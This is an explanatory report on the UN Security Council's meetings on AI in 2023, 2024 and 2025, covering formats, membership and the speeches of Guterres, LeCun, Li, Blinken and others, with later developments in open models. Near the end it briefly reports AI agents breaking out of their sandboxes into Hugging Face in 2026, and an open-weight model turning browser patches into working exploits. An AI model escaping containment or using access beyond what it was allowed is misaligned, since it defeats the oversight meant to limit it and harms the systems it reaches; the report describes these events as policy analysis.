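# The UN Security Council's meetings on AI under the United States (December 2024) and the Republic of Korea (September 2025)

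## What does it mean for the Security Council to hold a meeting on AI?

The United Nations Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Most of the Council's work concerns particular wars and crises, but it also meets on general subjects. Between 2023 and 2025 it held three formal meetings on artificial intelligence (AI), chaired by the United Kingdom on 18 July 2023, the United States on 19 December 2024, and the Republic of Korea from 24 to 26 September 2025.

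All three meetings consisted of speeches, and the Council took no decision on AI at any of them. How much these speeches matter depends on who chose the subject, who could ask to speak, and what the Council would have to do to go beyond speeches.

### The chair and the format

The presidency of the Council rotates monthly among its members, in the English alphabetical order of their names. The president runs the meetings and plans the month's programme, usually reserving one or two events for subjects of special interest to its own country, which diplomats call "signature events". The UN Security Council's *Assessment of the work of the Security Council* (2024), Malta's report on its presidency in April 2024, lists 30 formal meetings, including 22 public briefings and two open debates. Malta's two signature events were on children cut off from humanitarian aid and on young people in the Mediterranean.

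AI came before the Council in the same way. The December 2024 meeting was one of the United States' signature events, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent New York organisation that follows the Council's work. The organisation's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies the September 2025 meeting as Korea's. A meeting on AI is therefore evidence that one government wanted to hold it. The other fourteen members allowed it onto the programme, which is a much weaker sign of interest.

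Before the meeting, the president circulates a concept note, a short paper that states the meeting's purpose and lists questions for speakers to address. The presiding country sends the note to the Secretary-General as a letter, and it receives a document number, which was S/2023/528 for the British meeting and S/2025/593 for the Korean one. The note can influence the discussion, but speakers do not have to answer its questions.

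The president also proposes a format. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), known as "Note 507", sets out the Council's working methods, which its members revised in December 2024. Under these rules, a "briefing" is a meeting at which invited speakers inform the Council and its members may then reply. An "open debate" may include briefings, but states outside the Council can also ask to speak. In a "debate", the only outside states that may ask to speak are those with a direct concern or a special interest in the matter. The meetings of 2023 and 2024 were briefings, and the one in 2025 was an open debate. Speakers use these terms loosely. Secretary-General António Guterres, for example, called the 2023 briefing a debate.

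The Council invites outside speakers under two of its rules of procedure. Rule 37 covers states that are not members of the Council, and rule 39 covers UN officials and other people who can inform it. The AI researchers who addressed the Council in 2023 and 2024 spoke under rule 39.

Under the Council's working methods, briefers should keep to 15 minutes and everyone else to five. Speakers who agree with an earlier statement are encouraged to say so without repeating it. Five minutes is perhaps 600 words, and speakers use much of that to thank the chair and describe what their own countries are doing. A government that doesn't mention autonomous weapons or loss of control may have used its time on something else, so the omission is poor evidence of its position.

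Members speak in an order drawn by lot and then adjusted for rank, so that presidents and ministers speak before ambassadors. The country chairing the meeting normally speaks last. In December 2024, however, the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, gave the United States' statement directly after the invited experts spoke, before any other member.

### From a speech to a decision

The Council's strongest instrument is the resolution, which needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The decisions in a resolution can bind every UN member state. A presidential statement ranks lower. The president reads it out without a vote once all fifteen members have agreed on its wording, so any elected member can block a statement, just as any permanent member can block a resolution.

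A debate can lead to either kind of text, and the working methods allow the Council to adopt one some time after an open debate, so that it can take in what the speakers raised. By the time Korea took the chair, the Council had adopted very little on AI. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a forecast for that September, lists the Council's documents on the subject as the records of the two earlier meetings and one presidential statement from October 2024, which Switzerland drafted and which concerns science and technology in general. The Korean debate ended on 26 September, when the chair adjourned the meeting after the last speaker.

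UN staff publish a verbatim record of every public meeting, with speeches in other languages translated. Anyone can find a record by entering its symbol in the UN's online document system. The record of the July 2023 meeting is S/PV.9381, where S stands for the Security Council, PV for *procès-verbal* (French for a written record of proceedings), and 9381 means that it was the Council's 9,381st meeting. The December 2024 meeting is S/PV.9821 and the September 2025 debate is S/PV.10005. The UN has also published unofficial transcripts of the September 2025 debate, made by speech-recognition software, which misspell many of the speakers' names.

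### The first meeting, July 2023

James Cleverly, then the British foreign secretary, opened the meeting of 18 July 2023, titled "Artificial intelligence: opportunities and risks for international peace and security", and shared the chair with the British ambassador, Barbara Woodward. The record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), begins with three briefings, followed by the fifteen members' replies. Guterres thanked Britain for convening the Council's first debate on AI and urged members to approach the technology with "a learner's mindset". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that governments could not leave the development of powerful AI to a few competing firms. He wanted governments to build up their own means of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and flaws, since otherwise they would depend on what the companies chose to tell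 them. Yi Zeng, of the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguished military AI from AI for peace, such as systems that detect disinformation or defend computer networks.

### What the rest of the UN did in the meantime

At that first meeting, Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body to help govern AI, with possible models including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In October 2023 he set up an advisory body of experts to work out the options. Its final report did not recommend an agency for the time being and instead proposed lighter arrangements, chiefly a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. If the risks grew, the experts wrote, states might have to consider an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement.

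The General Assembly was working on the subject too. Its resolutions on such matters are not binding, but no state can veto them. On 21 March 2024 it adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, led by the United States. The resolution concerns "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, and it also raises digital divides and threats to human rights. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, led by China, on helping countries build their own capacity in AI. Each sponsor then set up a "group of friends", an informal group of states that promotes a subject at the UN. The United States formed its group with Morocco, and China co-chairs the other with Zambia.

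World leaders took up the experts' two main proposals at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. The summit adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to Assembly resolution 79/1. In the Compact, states decided to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to begin a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN. Three months later, Guterres told the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) that the Compact was the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance.

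The Assembly settled the details almost a year later, in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, balanced across the world's regions, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government delegates. It reports each year to the Global Dialogue, which meets alternately in Geneva and New York alongside existing UN conferences. Neither body has powers close to those of a nuclear inspectorate. In December 2024, the Assembly had also adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, drafted by the Netherlands and Korea, the two countries behind the REAIM summits on the same subject.

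Statements about UN governance of AI may be warmer in 2025 only because governments had something new to welcome. In July 2023, such governance was still an idea. By December 2024, its supporters could point to a promise, and Guterres urged states to keep it quickly. By September 2025, the General Assembly had agreed the terms of both bodies, and a government could praise them without proposing anything further.

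Council members also met informally in Arria-formula meetings, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. One or more members convene these meetings, which cannot produce a Council decision. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on 19 December 2023 about AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation. Another, on 17 May 2024, covered the broader subject of science's potential for peace and security. On 4 April 2025, less than six months before Korea's presidency, Korea, Greece and France held one on safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI. According to Security Council Report, most participants in the April meeting wanted the Council to keep discussing AI, and several thought the technology could help the Council itself, for instance by giving peacekeepers earlier warning of violence. One member suggested regular reviews of new technologies,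 like those some of the Council's committees already carry out. Another stressed state sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs.

### Who sat at the table

The Council's membership changed considerably over these 26 months. The table combines the official membership lists for 2023 and 2024 with the speakers listed for 24 September 2025 in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a press summary of the debate's first sitting. It also marks former members who returned in 2025 to speak as guests.

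| States | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | members | members | members |
| Ecuador, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland | members | members | Ecuador, Japan, Malta and Switzerland as guests |
| Albania, Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, United Arab Emirates | members | – | Albania, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates as guests |
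| Algeria, Guyana, Republic of Korea, Sierra Leone, Slovenia | – | members | members |
| Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama, Somalia | – | – | members |

The regular steps in the table come from the election calendar. The Assembly fills five of the ten elected seats each year, and the UN Charter bars a departing member from immediate re-election. After two years all ten seats have new members, so no elected member from July 2023 could still have been on the Council in September 2025.

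Turnover in membership makes "the Council's view" of AI hard to track. Five members left and five joined between the December 2024 and September 2025 meetings. Suppose six members had raised some danger in December and eleven raised it in September. If all the new members cared about the danger and the members they replaced did not, the count would rise by five without any government changing its position. Between the first meeting and the third, turnover alone could move such a count by ten out of fifteen.

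The open format of 2025 also distorts comparisons with the two earlier meetings. More than fifty guests, including the European Union and the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked to take part and spoke over the three days. Because there were so many more speakers, almost any demand will have more supporters in September 2025 than in the earlier meetings. Governments that ask to speak in a debate on AI are also likely to be the ones with something to say about it.

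A safer method is to compare each state's own statements across the meetings. At least nine governments spoke at all three: the five permanent members, Ecuador, Japan, Malta and Switzerland. In 2025, Ecuador, Japan and Switzerland spoke on 25 September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, and Malta spoke on 26 September, according to the United Nations transcript of the final sitting. Another nine governments spoke twice: Mozambique in 2023 and 2024; Albania, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in 2023 and 2025; and Algeria, Guyana, Korea, Sierra Leone and Slovenia in 2024 and 2025.

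A country's statements at different meetings may come from different governments. All three countries that chaired these meetings changed governments between the first meeting and the last: Britain in July 2024, the United States in January 2025 and Korea in June 2025.

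## What was the Council told in December 2024 under the United States?

The United States wanted its meeting of 19 December 2024 to build on the Council's earlier discussions of new technology and on governments' recent work on AI. Its concept note posed several questions, and Security Council Report summarised four of them in its preview of the meeting:

1. How can the international community ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly?
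2. How can it govern AI in a way that contributes to peace and security and also narrows digital divides?
3. What more can states do to build an international "ecosystem" that finds and reduces the risks of AI, without a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation and deny developing countries the benefits?
4. What more can they do to ensure safeguards on military uses of AI?

The third question contains most of the American position. It rests on the assumption that badly coordinated rules slow innovation and reduce access for poorer countries. On that assumption, differences between countries' rules are a problem in their own right, alongside the risks of the technology. Companies that sell one product in many countries and would rather meet one set of requirements often hold this view. A government that thinks its society needs stricter rules would have to dispute the question's premise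 before answering it.

All four questions are about how to manage AI, not whether states should prohibit some uses. They name "the international community" and "member states" as the actors but leave out the Security Council, so a speaker could answer every question without proposing anything for the Council to do.

### Guterres's warning

Guterres spoke first. His main point was that AI was advancing faster than governments' ability to govern it. He also said AI tools were already helping in countries suffering from conflict by identifying food shortages, predicting where extreme weather would displace people, and finding landmines.

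Most of the speech was about dangers. Guterres said that AI was eroding human control over the use of force and that algorithms had reportedly already played a part in life-and-death decisions. He warned that an AI arms race would make misunderstandings and miscalculations more likely, and that cyberattacks using AI could cripple a country's essential services. He found combining AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming, and repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He also warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) could set off diplomatic crises or unrest. Finally, he described data centres' use of energy and water, and the rush for the minerals they need, as security risks because they create competition for resources.

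Some of these dangers were better established in 2024 than others. Data centres' demand for power could be measured, while Guterres's warning that "quantum AI systems" could one day breach the strongest defences was speculation. He named no conflict, weapon or incident, so ministers could not tell from the speech which dangers already existed and which might never arise.

His remedies were modest by comparison. He wanted states to set up the promised scientific panel and global dialogue, and to find new ways of financing AI in poorer countries. He said a world of AI "haves and have-nots" would be permanently unstable.

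### LeCun's case for open models

The next speaker was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI.

LeCun began by saying that AI will amplify human intelligence. He said that within a decade everyone would have a staff of AI assistants, which they would use through phones and smart glasses. The assistants would speed up science, help countries with ageing populations and contribute to work on climate change and cancer. He compared the likely effect to that of the printing press.

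LeCun based his argument for open models on this picture. If people get most of their information through AI assistants, the companies that make the assistants control people's "digital diet", as he called it, and many governments will not accept a handful of firms having that control. There must therefore be many assistants, varied enough to represent the world's cultures. Developers make an assistant by first training a foundation model, a large general-purpose system, and then fine-tuning it, or training it further for a particular use. The first step is expensive, so variety is affordable only if many developers can share it. LeCun concluded that foundation models must be free and open source, and that data centres in many countries should train them together.

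LeCun also predicted that free and open-source models would "inevitably" dominate. He said that software that serves as infrastructure always ends up open, as happened with the Internet and mobile networks. He cited Meta's Llama models as evidence. Users had downloaded them 650 million times since mid-2023, and developers had published 85,000 models derived from them. These figures show that many people wanted a model they could adapt, but not that open models were overtaking closed ones, because he gave no comparable figure for closed models and people may not use every model they download.

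He agreed that developers must test foundation models rigorously, but played down the dangers. He said that open-source platforms had historically been more secure than proprietary ones, and that predictions of a flood of AI-made disinformation had "clearly been overblown". He also said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk to humanity, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He was confident partly because he thought the systems were so limited. They did not understand the physical world, he said, had no persistent memory, could not "really reason or plan", and learned new skills more slowly than people or even animals.

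He did expect machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. Those later systems would work very differently, and they would stay under human control because guardrails would constrain them as unbreakable laws would constrain people. It is unclear when he thought this would happen, because two records of the speech place the phrase "probably over the next decade or two" differently. The UN Security Council's verbatim record attaches it to the sentence about obedience, suggesting that the systems would do people's bidding for only that long. The United Nations' *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)*, an automatic transcript, places it after the remark that superhuman AI "will not happen tomorrow", suggesting that it refers to when the technology would arrive. The transcript's version fits the rest of the speech better.

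LeCun made two proposals to the Council. The first was a joint international project to collect cultural material, place AI supercomputers in several regions and train a free "universal" foundation model across them. The second was to harmonise regulation so that it would not hinder open-source models, which would have suited his employer because it was giving its models away while its main American rivals sold access to theirs.

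### Li's case for public money

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University who co-directs its Human-Centered AI Institute, spoke by video link. In her written text, *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (2024), Li noted that she was speaking for herself and not for any organisation. She studies how machines see and act in three-dimensional space, and she took her examples from that field: precision farming, medical imaging and robots that search disaster zones.

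She shared LeCun's worry that a few large companies and countries control AI, which she attributed to the enormous amounts of computing power and data needed to train the systems. But her solution was public money. She said governments should treat AI as a strategic asset to invest in as well as a technology to regulate, and should fund basic research and education with a "moonshot mentality". She wanted something like the National AI Research Resource on a global scale. This American pilot programme gives researchers access to computing power and government data.

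Li's second proposal was a Multilateral AI Research Institute, a network of research centres that would pool money and experts from many countries. It would do research and set international norms for responsible AI, "rooted in democratic values". Basing norms on democratic values would be difficult at the UN, where many member states are not democracies. Li did not say who could join the institute.

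Third, she argued that policy should rest on evidence. Researchers had identified risks such as biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems, but still knew too little about their scale. She wanted a global research programme to fill the gaps. She was more cautious than LeCun, who had just told the Council that fears about disinformation were clearly exaggerated.

The UN has since done only part of what Li asked for. The scientific panel gives governments a common source of evidence, but states had promised the panel before she spoke. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 did not create a research institute with laboratories and shared computing power. Li's text links to an earlier white paper from her own institute that had already argued for one.

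Some governments have invested in public AI on their own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. The project is a good example of the investment Li had in mind, but it is national and doesn't give countries without supercomputers a way to train their own models.

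### Blinken's statement

Blinken then spoke for the United States, with a month left in office. He started with AI's benefits, saying scientists were using it to look for drugs against resistant bacteria, predict natural disasters and find materials for better car batteries. He said AI could speed up progress on nearly 80 per cent of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty and improving health, education and the environment by 2030.

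Blinken then described threats he called "tremendous". Hackers could use AI to make attacks more destructive and harder to trace. Repressive governments were using AI surveillance against journalists and dissidents. A malfunctioning algorithm in a weapon could start a conflict by accident. States and other groups were increasingly using AI to distort public opinion, and he expected this to get worse. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's briefing a few minutes earlier, in which he presented AI as hardly more dangerous than a textbook. Blinken thanked both experts and did not mention the disagreement.

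The longest part of his statement was a list of what the United States had done:

- It had obtained commitments from leading American AI companies to develop tools such as watermarks, which help people recognise AI-made content, and to protect their models from hackers.
- With Japan in the lead, the Group of Seven, a club of large advanced economies, had extended those commitments into a code of conduct for AI developers worldwide.
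- It had led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and supported the Chinese one that followed.
- In November 2024 it had launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose researchers would develop shared tests for AI systems.
- With the European Union and nine other countries, it had signed the first international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
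- Nearly 60 governments had joined its guidelines on military AI, under which senior officials should oversee AI in weapons.

He added a recent understanding with China about nuclear weapons, and American training and data projects in other countries.

Nearly everything on this list was voluntary. Companies could drop their commitments, the code of conduct contained recommendations, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. The exception was the treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the British representative called legally binding at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. But a state that signs a treaty is normally not bound until it also ratifies it. The United States had also done most of this work outside the Security Council, with partners it chose or in the General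 Assembly.

Blinken's conclusion went further than his list and his concept note. He argued that the Council had adapted to earlier threats such as terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and would have to do the same for AI to keep its responsibility for peace. He asked members to help "set, update and eventually enforce" international norms on AI, but didn't say which norms, or whether enforcement would mean sanctions, inspections or something milder. The Council had almost nothing to enforce yet because there were so few binding rules, as Blinken acknowledged by saying "eventually". The request was still striking from an American Secretary of State, given the Council's power to bind every state.

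### Can AI reason and plan?

LeCun's statement that AI systems could not "really reason or plan" was doubtful when he made it. Two weeks before the meeting, the American company OpenAI had released the full version of o1, a model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Ministers would have understood LeCun to mean that AI couldn't do work that requires reasoning, and by July 2025 that was false. That month, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school pupils write complete proofs. A sceptic could still say that a machine that writes a correct proof isn't "really" reasoning.

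Planning improved too. Mozilla cites measurements by METR, an American research organisation that rates the tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Work of that length involves breaking a problem into parts and recovering from mistakes. The research group Epoch AI tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

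Some of the other weaknesses he listed have lasted longer. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff. Researchers are still working on AI's grasp of the physical world. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes computer scientists who find language models too limited and are turning to "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave.

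LeCun is now one of them. He announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta, where he had worked since 2013, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. He is its executive chairman and remains a professor at New York University. According to Fortune (2025), the company aims to build systems that understand physics, have persistent memory and plan complex actions. These are largely the abilities he had told the Council were missing. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026) reported that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

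He has not softened his view of the existing technology, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he considers large language models a dead end. The size of the investment shows that others take his diagnosis seriously, but it isn't evidence that he is right. It also gives him a financial interest, which he did not have when he spoke to the Council, in the view that language models have reached their limits.

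### Did open models come to dominate?

LeCun used the term "open source" loosely. In *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) says a model has "open weights" if anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it. It is "open source" if the developer also releases the training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild it. Lambert classes Llama as open weights. The Swiss public model is open source, but few prominent models are. Mozilla checked 16 notable "open" releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

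Under the looser meaning, open models have stayed close to the best closed ones but have not caught up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the day each major open model became available with the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
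| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

Five months before LeCun's speech, Llama lagged about as far behind closed models as the best open model did two years after the speech. The true gap may be larger, since companies can have stronger unreleased models. The gap also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model matched the scores closed models had reached on cybersecurity tasks six to seven months earlier.

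LeCun's prediction looks more accurate if dominance is measured by use. Mozilla examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights. But OpenRouter's figures leave out developers who buy access to a closed model directly from its maker, so they probably overstate the share of open models. In Mozilla's own survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, but open models were less likely to move from trials into finished products. Open models are a large part of the market but do not dominate it. LeCun said they would "inevitably" do so, but he gave no date.

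He was also thinking of a world in which many cultures have their own models. Seven of the eight open models at the top of the OpenRouter ranking came from China. A government that runs a Chinese model on its own computers gains some independence, because the developer cannot switch it off, but still depends on a few foreign companies for the next version.

### What Meta did with open release

Meta, LeCun's main example of openness, moved away from open models soon after his speech. Llama 4 came out in 2025 to mixed reviews, and VentureBeat reported admissions that the company had gamed the tests used to compare models. Meta stopped releasing Llama models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reorganised its AI research that summer. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot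 from Meta's open-source strategy.

Meta partly returned to open release later that year. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a home computer, under a permissive licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). In October it released the weights of a much larger model, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But it kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, to itself, giving security and performance as its reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

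The larger open model also comes with conditions, which Lambert (2026) lists in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta, products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms extend to what the model writes and to models derived from it.

LeCun had offered open models as a way to free governments from dependence on a handful of companies, but the supply of open models depended on those same companies. Meta could stop releasing its best work whenever its strategy changed, and within 16 months it did. Li's proposal for public investment would have avoided this weakness, but it would have cost governments much more. LeCun's idea of a free universal model, trained across several regions, would also have avoided it, but no group of governments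 has built one.

His concern about regulation had some basis. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 officials in Washington debated a ban affecting open AI and decided against it.

### Is AI more dangerous than a search engine?

LeCun made two claims about danger. The first was that there was no evidence that current AI threatened humanity's survival. He limited this to the systems of December 2024, and nothing those systems have done since has proved him wrong. But it was a weak reassurance, because the Council was discussing a technology that he expected to make "dramatic progress" within ten years.

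His second claim was that AI posed no significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. Whether or not that was true in 2024, it is false of the models available in 2026. A search engine can help a skilled attacker find information about a software flaw, but some of these models can build the attack itself. Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the program's public code before the update reaches users, which gives attackers a short time to study a fix and work out the flaw. Lee, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that the model could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

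The test also complicates LeCun's point that open-source software has historically been more secure. The usual argument is that public code lets many people find and repair flaws. But it also gives attackers early notice of each repair, and AI makes it easier to act on that notice. One experiment on one browser cannot show which effect is larger, but some supporters of open models have begun to reconsider. After a series of serious security disclosures in October 2026, Lambert wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He described the month as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, though he also saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working.

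No speaker gave the Council figures to support their claims about disinformation. LeCun said the fears were overblown, Guterres and Blinken said AI was manipulating public opinion, and Sierra Leone's representative warned that AI-driven campaigns could damage fragile societies in Africa. The two sides may also have been talking about different things. LeCun denied that AI had caused a flood of false content, while Blinken said that governments and other groups were using AI to try to deceive people. Both could be true if many actors try and few succeed. Given what the Council heard that morning, the best-supported position was Li's, that researchers didn't yet know the scale of the problem.

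### Will guardrails hold?

LeCun's last claim, that superintelligent systems will obey, cannot be tested yet because nobody has built one. He said they would be very different from today's systems, so he can reply that misbehavior by a current system is not evidence against his claim.

Such a case arose in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what people asked of them. He blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and considered such incidents entirely preventable.

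The guardrails LeCun described to the Council in December 2024 would shape what an AI system tries to do, whereas a sandbox limits what it can reach. A sandbox's failure therefore doesn't prove that guardrails will fail. But people have to design both, and by LeCun's own account one of the world's leading AI companies designed its sandbox badly, even though that is the easier job. He told the Council that guardrails would work like laws that nobody can break, but he didn't say how engineers would build them or how anyone could check them before relying on them. Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, gave the Council a much less reassuring view nine months later.

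## What did the Republic of Korea do differently in September 2025?

Korea asked what the Security Council itself should do about AI. The American questions of December 2024 had been about states and "the international community". The Korean concept note, which Ambassador Cha (2025) circulated in *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, also contains four questions, but three of them concern the Council:

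1. How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development to that end?
2. How can the Council help ensure responsible uses of AI that comply with international law and support peace talks, conflict prevention, peacekeeping, recovery after wars and early warning?
3. What are the most urgent risks from the misuse of AI, and how can the Council help address them "through its tools and mandates"?
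4. How can the Council strengthen the work on responsible AI already under way in the UN and elsewhere?

The Council's tools include sanctions, arms embargoes and investigations. A mandate is the set of tasks the Council gives to a peacekeeping mission or another UN body. A government that took the third question literally would have to say which of these could help against, for instance, AI-made disinformation. Cha gave no example, but said the Council had a part to play because some risks cut across several fields and might fall outside the remit of every other UN process. This anticipated the objection of governments that preferred to leave AI to those other processes. The Korean questions did not include the American concern that a patchwork of rules would slow innovation.

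On military AI, the United States had asked what more states could do to ensure safeguards, whereas Korea invited them to describe how they develop and use AI, including in their armed forces. Korea's request is easier to answer and lets governments compare their practices, although each will describe its own in the best light. Some took up the invitation. According to the United Nations transcript of the second day, Singapore's foreign minister listed the principles behind his country's military AI. Ukraine's foreign minister said his country was using AI to develop air defences and testing it for clearing mines.

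Sangjin Kim, the Korean diplomat who presented the month's programme to reporters, said his country wanted the AI debate to be an open exchange of views and planned no outcome document, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for September*. He also said the debate would not focus on North Korea's use of AI, or on the United States blocking exports of Korean chips to China. Both are concrete cases of AI affecting security, and setting them aside kept the debate general. Kim answered "Not at all" when a reporter asked whether the Council, deadlocked over Ukraine and Gaza, might hold a meeting that used AI to find a solution.

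### Three days and 83 speakers

Korea seems to have settled on the format late. On 29 August, Security Council Report still expected a high-level briefing, at which normally only Council members would have responded to the briefers. Four days later, its *Security Council Programme of Work for September 2025* (2025) described an open debate, with one invited speaker from industry and one from academia. In the end Korea invited two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi. The Council had heard from a founder of Anthropic in 2023 and from Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024, but in 2025 nobody briefed it on behalf of an AI company.

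The debate took three sittings, on 24, 25 and 26 September, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our September Forecast* (2025). The official record has three matching parts, S/PV.10005 and two "resumptions". The title of the UN video of the last sitting gives the date as 25 September, evidently by mistake. The UN's Spanish page for the same sitting, *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025), gives 26 September, and Türkiye's deputy foreign minister, who spoke first that day, said the debate was in its third day.

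Over the three sittings, 83 participants spoke, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Republic of Korea, in *Republic of Korea Demonstrates Leadership in International Peace and Security* (2025). The United Nations list for the second sitting has 42 names and the list for the third has 11, which leaves about 30 for the first. The sittings lasted seven hours in total, or about five minutes a speaker including the briefings and the chair's introductions, although Korea had asked for no more than three minutes each. Korea had also encouraged countries to speak in groups. Iceland's foreign minister spoke for the five Nordic countries, including Denmark, which had already spoken for itself as a Council member.

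Many of the speakers were senior. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the meeting, the first Korean president to do so. The presidents of Somalia and Slovenia and the prime minister of Greece spoke for Council members. The guests included the presidents of Poland, Portugal and Kyrgyzstan and the prime ministers of Fiji and the Netherlands. Most speakers on the second day were foreign ministers or their deputies.

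The timing helps explain this turnout, because leaders were already in New York for the General Assembly's annual high-level week. In June 2024, when no such gathering was under way, nearly 70 speakers took part in Korea's open debate on threats in cyberspace, according to the United Nations (2025). The AI debate attracted perhaps 15 more speakers, in a much more convenient week. That is a sign of wide interest in AI, though the topic was not uniquely popular.

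### Guterres's four priorities

Secretary-General Guterres described much the same dangers as he had nine months earlier, but this time he organised his requests under four priorities.

The first was human control over the use of force. He repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He also said that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, only humans should decide whether to use them.

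His second priority was a coherent set of global rules covering AI systems "from design to deployment to decommissioning". For military systems he wanted legal reviews, human accountability and safeguards against misuse. He also urged states to act on his earlier recommendation to the General Assembly that they begin a dedicated process on military AI, open to every state.

The third was reliable information in places at risk of conflict. Guterres asked governments, online platforms, the media and civil society to work together against AI-made deception aimed at peace talks, humanitarian access and elections. He also wanted ways to quickly establish who had produced and who had spread a piece of content.

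The last priority Guterres listed was closing what he called the AI capacity gap by helping poorer countries with training, data and computing power. He had published options for funding this, all of them voluntary.

Guterres used "human control" to mean that a person should decide whether to use a weapon. None of his four priorities was about losing control of AI systems in general. Bengio, who spoke next, doubted whether people would be able to control advanced AI.

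### Bengio's briefing

Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, spoke by video link. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 independent experts review the evidence on advanced AI. Thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN back the project. He had also recently founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design.

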